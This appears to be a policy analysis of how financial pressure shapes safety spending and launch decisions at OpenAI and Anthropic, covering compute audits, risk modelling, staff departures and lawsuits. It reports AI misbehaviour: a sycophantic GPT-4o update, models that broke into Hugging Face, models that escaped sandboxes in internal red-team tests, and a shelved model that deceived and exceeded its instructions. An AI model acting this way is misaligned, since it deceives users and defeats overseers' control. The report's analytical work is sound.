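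The Superalignment team apparently received much less than 20% of even the 2023 amount. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team.

When US senators asked later in 2024 whether OpenAI would honour the promise, the company said it was doing so and had always meant the compute for safety work across the whole company. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement was about aligning superintelligent AI, while the answer to the senators was about "AI safety", which covers much more. OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep the promise as originally worded. To check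 whether it does, outsiders would need a running total of its safety compute since 2023 and a definition of what counts as safety.

The episode is weak evidence about the effect of losses. OpenAI depended on investors, but it was also short of chips and competing with Google and Anthropic. Any of these could explain why the team's requests failed.

### Staff and grants

Anthropic has written that hundreds of its people work on safeguards against the risks of AI. That number is hard to interpret without Anthropic's total staff at the time, since 300 people would be 10% of a company of 3,000 but 5% of one of 6,000. The count may include people who investigate misuse by customers as well as researchers.

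In December 2023, OpenAI launched a $10 million grant programme for outside research on aligning superintelligent AI. That is about 0.03% of what the company spent in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, may provide much more. In October 2025, it committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", meaning ways to protect society from harm by AI. It did not specify a timetable or how the money would be split between the two causes, so the amount that will go to safety is unknown. The Foundation's wealth is largely in OpenAI shares, so its ability to pay for safety work depends on investors' continued confidence in OpenAI's growth.

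All these figures come from two standalone companies. They cannot show whether developers with rich parents, such as Google DeepMind, devote more to safety.

### How the definition changes the share

Dean and Larsen (2026) give an illustrative breakdown of a developer's compute in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Research that improves capabilities takes 64%, other research takes 4%, and classifiers that check for misuse take another 4%. Customers use about a fifth, and 7% is idle.

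Suppose that three-quarters of the "other research" is safety research and the rest is product work. Suppose also that the 64% includes 3 percentage points of safety research that also improves the model, 1 point of security testing and 6 points of work on product reliability, such as reducing false answers. Safety's share then depends on which of these activities the company counts as safety.

| What counts as safety (each row adds to those above) | Share of all compute | Share of research and misuse-checking compute |
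|---|---|---|
| Safety research with little effect on capabilities | 3% | 4% |
| Safety research that also improves the model | 6% | 8% |
| Security testing | 7% | 10% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 11% | 15% |
| Product reliability | 17% | 24% |

The company could truthfully report 3% or 24% for the same allocation of computing power, depending on how it defines safety. A broad definition could also hide a cut. If the company moved 2 points from the first row to product reliability, its broadest share would still be 24%, but its research on safety alone would fall by two-thirds. A company that needs revenue has a reason to make this switch, because customers pay for reliability.

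### Logging and auditing compute

Dean and Larsen want developers to publish such breakdowns regularly and let outsiders check them. Their proposal has four steps:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log records who owns it, the type of chip, the time, and the code and data it used.
2. The company converts chip hours into a common unit, because some chips are more powerful than others. It then classifies each job by whether it improves capabilities. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capability work.
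3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. It adds an estimate of the error and describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classed as non-capability work. Projects that use more compute are more likely to be in the sample.
4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

Dean and Larsen would first put these reports in the safety frameworks that a California law, SB 53, requires. Later, they would move the reports to financial disclosures or another channel where false statements carry real legal liability. Even then, they warn, executives might lie, or staff might misclassify work without telling the company's leaders.

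An auditor also has to look for chips that do not appear in the log. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a developer could follow every rule on the compute its auditors can see and do forbidden work elsewhere. Lifland, Dean and Larsen published their proposals through the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants developers to slow down. The audits are mainly meant to make a limit on capability research enforceable.

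Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss capability research. That makes sense for enforcing a limit, but reports that follow this approach would understate safety work.

The audits may also be too inaccurate to detect a modest cut in safety research. Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could withstand developers' efforts to evade a slowdown, but they believe extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could exceed the entire 4% that their example gives to non-capability research. The audits would still be accurate enough to detect a large shift away from capability research.

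Reports every two weeks, even imperfect ones, could show whether the share of resources going to safety falls before funding rounds or after rivals' releases. Anthropic's figure covers only one week in July, so it cannot show such changes.

### Taking compute from research or from customers

If a developer's total compute is fixed, more compute for safety means less for capability research or for customers. Gan's model compares the two. A developer gives a share x of its compute to capability research, s to safety research and i to customers, so that

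x + s + i = 1

Capability, F, rises from 0, when AI can automate coding, to 1, when it outperforms the best human experts in general. Its speed is

φ(F)·√(xK)

where K is the developer's total compute and φ(F) reflects the fact that better models speed up research. Because of the square root, halving research's share slows progress by 29% at any given moment. The growth of compute makes up for part of this, so the developer would finish in about 22 months instead of 18.

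Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers all later risk. The chance of catastrophe in a given month, if none has yet happened, is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed]·e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model of capability F in use for a month, and k is the danger of training a more capable one. Slower research means more months of exposure to h, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. Doubling the compute for safety speeds up learning by about a fifth, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute (for example, the developer learns from models already in use) and the rest has diminishing returns.

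Gan starts with 50% of compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Safety therefore gets 9% of research compute, somewhat more than Anthropic's 6%. The chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75% or 25%, as in Gan's racing model. The 75% and the effectiveness of safety research both come from an example by the AI Futures Project, the latter on the assumption that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates.

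In the main case, a regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the value they would have received from AI services before the end point. If all the extra safety compute comes from customers at a constant rate, safety's share of compute rises from 5% to 14.8%, and customers' share falls from 45% to 35.2%. Moving more of the safety work to the early months is even more effective, cutting the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or to 14% if it starts at 25%.

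Whether customers or capability research should give up the next unit of compute depends on what happens once capability research is finished.

| Source of extra safety compute | Risk reduction per unit of services lost |
|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the compute it later frees | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 0.111 |

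Taking compute for safety from research reduces risk by 25% more than taking it from customers, because safety knowledge has longer to build up. But customers then wait longer for the best model and for the chips that research no longer needs. If they can use all those chips, the wait is a large loss, and taking the compute from customers is a smaller one. The two losses are equal when customers can use 63.5% of all compute after research ends.

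The answer also depends on the share of compute that research already uses. If research uses more than 64%, taking compute from it is the better choice even if customers could use all the compute this frees. Gan concludes that Anthropic is above this level, because at least 73% of its compute spending in 2026 did not serve paying customers. That conclusion is uncertain because Gan's calibration allows customers to account for as much as 38%, which would leave 62% for everything else, and some of that is not capability research. Safety research might also be less effective than the model assumes. If it were less than about a sixth as effective as assumed, taking compute from customers would reduce risk by more than taking it from research.

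### The cost to a developer that needs revenue

Gan's model has no prices, so it includes the services that customers lose but not the money the developer loses, which matters much more to a company that is using up its cash. Serving customers is the only one of the three uses that brings in money immediately.

In Gan's main case, customers lose 22% of their compute. If OpenAI cut its customers' compute by the same share in 2027 and its revenue fell in proportion, it would take in $23 billion less than the $105 billion it expects, while paying for the same chips. Its cash burn would rise from $40 billion to about $63 billion.

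| OpenAI's runway from the end of 2026 | Current plan | With 22% less compute for customers |
|---|---|---|
| Higher estimate of its cash | 2.8 years | 1.8 years |
| Lower estimate of its cash | 1.3 years | 10 months |

Anthropic would lose about $15 billion a year at its third-quarter rate of sales. That would turn its adjusted profit into a loss, but the amount is only about 6% of the $247 billion the company had available after its share sale. Both companies might lose less if they raised prices or turned away the customers who pay least. If revenue fell by only 11.5%, as the value of the services does in Gan's model, OpenAI would lose $12 billion.

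If OpenAI took the same compute from capability research, it would lose no revenue at first, but the research would finish about 1.2 months late by Gan's equations. A company worried only about this year's cash would therefore cut capability research before it cut service to customers. But even a delay of a few weeks can matter just before a funding round or a rival's release. A developer that depends on both customers and investors has a financial reason to protect compute for both service and capability research, and little financial reason to protect research into rare catastrophes.

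In Gan's model, safety research is more valuable early on because it reduces all the risk that follows. Customers also lose less from it at that stage, when the AI models are weaker. But a loss-making company can least afford that research in its early years, when its revenue is usually lowest.

A developer with plenty of cash can also rent more chips, an option the model leaves out. Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute at short notice in the third quarter of 2026, far more than its safety research probably used all year. It could have added safety compute in the same way, though at a high price, without taking any from researchers or customers. OpenAI would have to find the money first, which is probably the most direct way a shortage of money could hold back safety research.

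A limit on capability research at all developers might ease the pressure. Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping it at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by a year. In their example of a milder limit, capability research falls to about a fifth of compute, customers' share rises from about a fifth to about half, and non-capability research grows from 4% to 11%. Developers could then reduce their losses while doing more safety research, provided customers bought the extra compute at a price that covered its cost. A developer that made the same change alone would also have more compute to sell at first, but it could lose those customers once its rivals had better models.

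## Decisions on releases, safety rules and safety staff

Individual decisions can reveal more than average safety spending about what a developer does when a safeguard would prevent a launch. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have made several such decisions that left a public record. The record usually includes the company's stated reason, which may not be its actual reason, and a critic's competing explanation. It sometimes also mentions money or rivals.

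### A flattering ChatGPT update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, praised bad ideas, and encouraged users' anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's own review, published that May, the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had limited flattery. The new version did well in standard tests, and users in a trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released it. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch.

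ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a small change in how much they enjoyed it could affect sales. Critics blamed the mistake on OpenAI's wish to keep people using the product. OpenAI's own account mentioned neither revenue nor rivals. An immediate shortage of cash is an unlikely cause, because OpenAI had agreed its large investment from SoftBank less than a month earlier. A profitable company that trained its model on the same ratings could have made the same mistake, but a company that needs growth has more reason to give users' approval more weight than testers' doubts.

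### Anthropic's revised safety policy

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop whatever its rivals did. The new version separates the steps Anthropic will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It also commits the company to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

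Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests for dangerous capabilities often had ambiguous results, which made it hard to convince others that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability. Governments had not adopted the rules that Anthropic hoped its policy would encourage. One company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by a well-funded state. If careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worried that without fixed limits the danger could rise gradually without ever causing alarm.

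Rivalry, unlike lack of money, is therefore a documented reason for this change. Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round less than two weeks before the change. But that same month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a podcast that "the pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). He added that Anthropic was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold a year, and that its safety work made the commercial pressure harder to bear.

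These remarks are the most direct testimony from an executive that financial survival and safety conflict. However, Amodei did not name a safeguard that Anthropic had given up, and the remarks also benefited the company by advertising its growth and presenting it as more careful than its competitors. Nor do they make clear where the pressure comes from. On another occasion Amodei said that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company". There he feared that rivals would drive Anthropic into bankruptcy, much like the race in which the company that comes second does not survive.

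Later events suggest that Anthropic dropped the promise more because of rivalry than because it feared running out of money. When Amodei spoke, the company's run-rate revenue was $14 billion, and he had predicted as much as $70 billion of revenue by 2028. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was already earning at a rate close to $70 billion a year and had ample cash. If money had been the main concern, it could then have restored the promise. Instead, as Mowshowitz interprets the company's filing, it would still slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry did. The comparison isn't perfect, since Anthropic had also signed hundreds of billions of dollars of compute commitments.

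### Holding back Mythos Preview

In April 2026, two months after it loosened its policy, Anthropic limited its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations. It said the model was far better at hacking than earlier ones, and it wanted these organisations to find and fix flaws in their software before hackers had similar tools. Other customers had to wait until June 9 for a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

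Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its most capable model. Some doubted that the model was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic did not cite money or rivalry among its reasons.

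The restriction on Mythos probably cost Anthropic less than two months of lost sales would suggest, because the company was short of chips and would have had to take any it used to serve Mythos from other paying customers or from research. Its revenue still more than doubled that quarter. The decision is good evidence that a booming company will give up some sales for safety, but it shows little about what a struggling one would do.

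Delays can also come from outside a company. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer, because of security concerns, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). That delay reflects the government's caution, so it is not evidence of OpenAI's own.

### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pause

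The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI had reduced some of the models' safeguards for hacking tests, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

On August 7, OpenAI found that an unreleased model, Astra, had performed so well in tests that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as the framework required.

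OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company stopped:

- Straight after the Hugging Face incident, it halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Some resumed fairly quickly under tighter controls.
- It paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
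- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and the run was still on hold on August 18.
- Many other jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. Safety research moved first.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not quantify them. As a rough upper estimate, if the two-week pause delayed the company's entire growth plan by two weeks, OpenAI would lose about $4.3 billion of the $105 billion in revenue it expects in 2027, because revenue that triples in a year grows by about 4% in two weeks. That loss is about a tenth of the cash it plans to burn that year. The real cost was probably much lower, because the pause covered one kind of training on some models, and OpenAI could use the idle chips for something else.

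The delay also had practical results. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own defences. The models found ways to escape from isolated computers, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks that should have been separate. A pause meant only for show would probably not have uncovered these faults.

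Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run that used tools. It then extended the monitoring, although this required considerable compute and its finances had not improved. So it could have afforded more monitoring earlier, and the incident prompted the change.

OpenAI's leaders did describe competition from rivals as a cost of pausing. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with other developers. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a later post in which the company argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. Anthropic had much more money and had told reporters in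 August that it did not need to slow down, as Constantin noted. OpenAI paused while its richer rival continued, which is the opposite of what the argument about losses predicts, although OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had just broken into Hugging Face.

### Releasing Astra and shelving its successor

The slowdown was brief. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra did have critical hacking ability, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for the release, but GPT-6 Astra was on sale by September 11, no more than five weeks after the first warning. Demand was so high that OpenAI ran short of chips and stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT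 Pro plan.

OpenAI followed Astra with two more models, Sol and Luna, later in September, and planned a fourth release for October. Gangwar (2026) calls this pace "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*. The October model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was to appear in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and to complete longer tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

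On September 28, OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown a high level of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorised task and one of reporting its actions honestly (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

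This is the clearest case of a loss-making developer giving up a launch while seeking investment, but OpenAI may not have acted against its financial interest. A business cannot easily give long tasks to a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done. Trout expects the market to punish frequent, visible faults like these, so a purely commercial manager might have made the same decision. Customers also still had GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the gap in its schedule lasted two months at most.

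Political pressure may also have played a part. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that OpenAI's management had to take responsibility for the actions of its agents. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that within days of the cancellation, California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation into safety at OpenAI and Anthropic.

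On the day it cancelled the model, OpenAI also proposed a stricter rule for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes a full "safety case", the kind of structured argument that nuclear operators use, as an aspiration. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. That is plausible after the events of September, but outsiders can't measure the slowdown because they have not seen the original release schedule.

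### The reported break-up of the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether new models could cause a catastrophe. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face incident. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams took over separate risks, such as biology and hacking, and nobody seems to have lost a job. OpenAI reportedly disbanded the team to streamline the company before selling shares to the public.

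OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson said it had leaders for hacking risks, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, who all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin's outlet admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. Constantin points out that the two sides describe much the same arrangement. They disagree about whether it is still a team.

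This is the only decision considered here for which preparing to raise money was a reported reason. It is also one of the hardest to interpret. Critics fear that no single group now sees all the risks. But one executive oversees them all, and OpenAI flagged Astra's hacking ability only about a week after the reported break-up, so the assessments were evidently continuing. A better test would be whether the reorganised staff have as much time and as much influence over launches as the old team had.

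At the same time, OpenAI was revising the team's rules, its Preparedness Framework, according to an August report, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The version being replaced, *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during the development of any model with critical abilities, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. But it lets the company's leaders reject the recommendations of its internal Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of a board committee. Such a rule can explain why OpenAI slowed Astra in August, but it doesn't guarantee that the company would do so again.

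### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

The researchers gave NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) no interviews, but each had described the dismissal on social media:

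- Balesni was told of a loss of trust over speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing the company's intellectual property.
- Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the incident. He was OpenAI's technical contact for that work, and said he received no details and nothing in writing.
- Wang was told that the reason was access to an executive's email. She said that she had once needed the access for work and had not managed to get the IT staff to remove it.

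Safety researchers fired by OpenAI warned in a joint letter that the dismissals were discouraging other staff from speaking openly. One of them, Balesni, wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken its rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader agreed with the letter's recommendations and denied that the company dismisses people for raising concerns. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company might reasonably guard from rivals and hackers. California law probably would not protect the researchers as whistleblowers,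 because it covers disclosures to the government or within a company, not to private groups.

Both accounts could be true. The researchers may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because they were also embarrassing the company. OpenAI had a commercial interest in controlling what outsiders learned about its failures while it was raising money and facing investigations. But neither side has documented a link to the funding round, and "near-term interests" could equally mean protecting secrets from competitors.

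Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR, but that has not happened. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, announced that METR and three other organisations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. This is an improvement on the six days that METR and another group, Redwood Research, had after the Hugging Face incident, but it does not show whether staff are now more afraid to talk to outside assessors.

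### What departing staff blame

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, resigned and published his reasons in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. He argued that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and need the rigour of a nuclear plant. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his main complaint as being that OpenAI's culture of rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He told an interviewer that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

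Robinson's testimony carries weight because he worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and saw its launches from the inside. His essay appeared five days after the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it concerns the ordinary pace of work, which one cancelled model does not change. He and OpenAI could both be right, because a developer can stop a model that fails its tests and still leave too little time for testing.

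His complaint resembles one that Jan Leike made in 2024. On leaving as co-leader of the Superalignment team, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). In reply, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accepted that meeting the company's safety standard might delay releases (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Several other safety leaders have left since, including Miles Brundage, Andrea Vallone and Johannes Heidecke, and Gizmodo has mocked the frequent turnover. Such turnover may weaken a safety team whatever causes it, but the departures alone do not show why people left, since rivals also compete for them.

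Researchers who resigned gave different reasons. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 and complained that the two companies were focused on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", but did not say what those pressures were (Tech Brew, 2026).

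Only Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who resigned that same week, objected to a specific way of making money. OpenAI had begun to show advertisements in ChatGPT, and Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports her concern that the chatbot could manipulate its users. People confide in ChatGPT, so advertisers might gain from what they reveal. OpenAI's need for revenue may explain the advertisements, which bring in money from people who pay little or nothing. But Anthropic, which was also spending heavily and depending on investors, mocked chatbot advertising in a Super Bowl commercial. Perhaps it was able to do so because it earned more of its money from businesses. A company's source of revenue may therefore matter as much as the size of its losses.

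### Decisions and funding dates

The dates of these decisions allow a rough check on whether safeguards weaken when money is short and recover after a funding round.

| Decision | Finances at the time | Do the stated reasons mention money or rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Large investment agreed a month earlier | Neither |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone, February 2026 | $30 billion round announced that month | Rivals |
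| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Start of a profitable quarter | Neither |
| OpenAI reorganises Preparedness work, July 2026 | Preparing to list its shares | Money, in a report that OpenAI disputes |
| OpenAI pauses training, August 2026 | Preparing to list its shares | Rivals, as a cost of pausing |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Seeking $30 billion | Neither |
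| OpenAI dismisses three researchers, around October 1, 2026 | Still seeking the money | Neither, though Balesni blames corporate interests |

The dates fit that prediction poorly. The flattering update and Anthropic's weaker promise both came soon after large investments, while OpenAI's most expensive restraint came just before and during fundraising. The reorganisation and the dismissals fit better, but the facts of both are disputed.

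The last four decisions all came within about three months of the Hugging Face incident, so they are not independent tests. The incident may have reversed the usual incentive. Investors who would normally welcome a fast launch might prefer a delay if they fear that another accident would bring lawsuits or a government ban. This would support the idea that dependence on investors can make a developer careful, but only after the danger has become visible. We can't tell how much of the caution came from investors, because the record includes no decision that OpenAI made in those months when its funding was already secure.

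### Gaps in the record

Journalists hear about safety decisions mainly when someone is angry enough to leak or resign. A manager who grants a request for two more weeks of testing doesn't make the news, so press reports probably exaggerate how often safety concerns are overruled. But reports can also miss cases where safety work suffers without an open dispute, such as when a team drops a planned experiment because it cannot get the chips, or never proposes a delay because it expects a refusal.

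Companies distort the record in the other direction, making themselves look more cautious. OpenAI announced its pause, explained its cancelled model and published its new security measures while regulators and investors were watching. It would have had much less reason to announce that it had shortened a test. Executives can also present a delay as caution when the model was not good enough, or blame rivals for a choice they would have made anyway.

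The companies hold better records internally. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes formal recommendations, which the company's leaders accept or reject. A dated list of the rejections, together with the release date planned before each round of testing began, would show whether leaders overruled the group more often as cash ran down or as a rival's launch approached. Researchers could also compare decisions in the months before each funding round with those in the months after it, though this would not show what the same leaders would have done with secure funding.

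## Lawsuits, settlements, insurance and political spending

Lawsuits can reveal some of the records that developers keep private, because a court can order a company to hand over its emails and test results. The threat of damages can also make a safeguard cheaper than going without it. But a developer that fears a claim may spend money on lawyers, insurance or politicians who might change the law, rather than on safeguards.

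### The main claims

| Claim | Sum at stake | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Authors against Anthropic, over pirated books | $1.5 billion | Anthropic settled in 2025 and is paying in instalments |
| The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI, over training on news articles | Not fixed | Unresolved when Anthropic settled |
| The Raine family and others against OpenAI, over deaths and other harm to users | Not fixed | Dozens of suits, many of them combined in one California proceeding |
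| Eight US states against OpenAI, over its safety claims and its use of children's data | Not fixed | Filed in October 2026 |
| Elon Musk against OpenAI, over its move away from being a nonprofit | $150 billion | A jury rejected it in May 2026 |
| xAI against OpenAI, over trade secrets | Not fixed | A judge dismissed it in June 2026 |

Only Musk's claim was for a stated sum larger than even the higher estimate of OpenAI's cash. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, puts it at $150 billion. Neither that suit nor xAI's concerned harm done by a model. xAI's suit failed because the company could not show that OpenAI had induced a former xAI engineer to take its secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). Both suits came from a competing developer or its owner. Some of OpenAI's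 legal costs therefore come from rivalry, and safer models would not have prevented them.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. OpenAI has since paid other publishers millions of dollars for licences, partly to avoid litigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*. Legal risk changed the company's behaviour in this case, but paying for articles does not make a model safer.

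### What the copyright settlement deterred

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. *Copyright Claimholders' Class Action Against Anthropic*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, puts the payment at about $3,000 per work, which implies roughly 500,000 works. A law professor quoted by Bloomberg Law said that books cost about $20 each and Anthropic should have bought them. At that price, the books would have cost about $10 million, so piracy would have been the cheaper choice only if the chance of having to pay the settlement was below 1 in 150.

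Anthropic downloaded the books in 2021 and 2022, when it had raised only about $700 million. It could not have paid $1.5 billion, so the judgment-proof model predicts too little care. But Meta, which could easily have paid, also downloaded books from LibGen, one of the libraries Anthropic used. Both companies may have expected to win in court. They argued that training a model is "fair use", a rule in US law that allows some copying without permission.

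US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, or $75 billion for 500,000 works. That was about 40% of Anthropic's $183 billion valuation at the time, and the company settled before trial for 2% of that maximum. Critics cited in The Conference Board's *Judge Preliminarily Approves Settlement in Anthropic Copyright Case* (2025) doubted that a payment of less than 1% of the company's valuation would deter anyone. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) called the settlement manageable for highly valued AI companies but perhaps less so for smaller ones. The settlement was larger relative to Anthropic's cash, however, and equaled more than a tenth of the $13 billion the company had just raised.

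The payment schedule depends partly on Anthropic's fundraising. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Anthropic paid $450 million in August 2026, and the next instalment is due by September 25, 2027, or 30 days after a qualifying funding event, whichever comes first. The share sale in November 2026 would presumably qualify. Such a clause protects claimants from a company raising money and spending it before paying them.

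The settlement covers only past conduct, and authors can still sue over what Anthropic's models write. The judge had also ruled that training on legally obtained books was fair use. The case therefore gave developers a reason to buy their books but not to test their models for longer.

### Deaths, shortened testing and the state suits

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide following months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI brought forward the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o to get ahead of Google, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. They also note that OpenAI's valuation later rose from $86 billion to $300 billion, and suggest that investors rewarded the rush. OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death and says ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

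The claim about testing has some support from outside the lawsuit. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI staff had complained that they had just one week to test GPT-4o. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners. But those tests looked for catastrophic risks, so extending them might not have revealed how the model would talk to a distressed teenager over several months. If the case reaches trial, the original launch schedule could become public, which would be better evidence than either side's account.

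*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen new complaints filed against the company over two days in October 2026. Four came from people who say its products harmed them, and one was a proposed class action over children's data. The other eight came from the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had already sued in June, and British Columbia in September.

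The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. Iowa alleges that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states also allege that OpenAI released one model after another with too little safety testing. The eight suits are not independent, because the states use the same lawyers and large parts of the text are identical.

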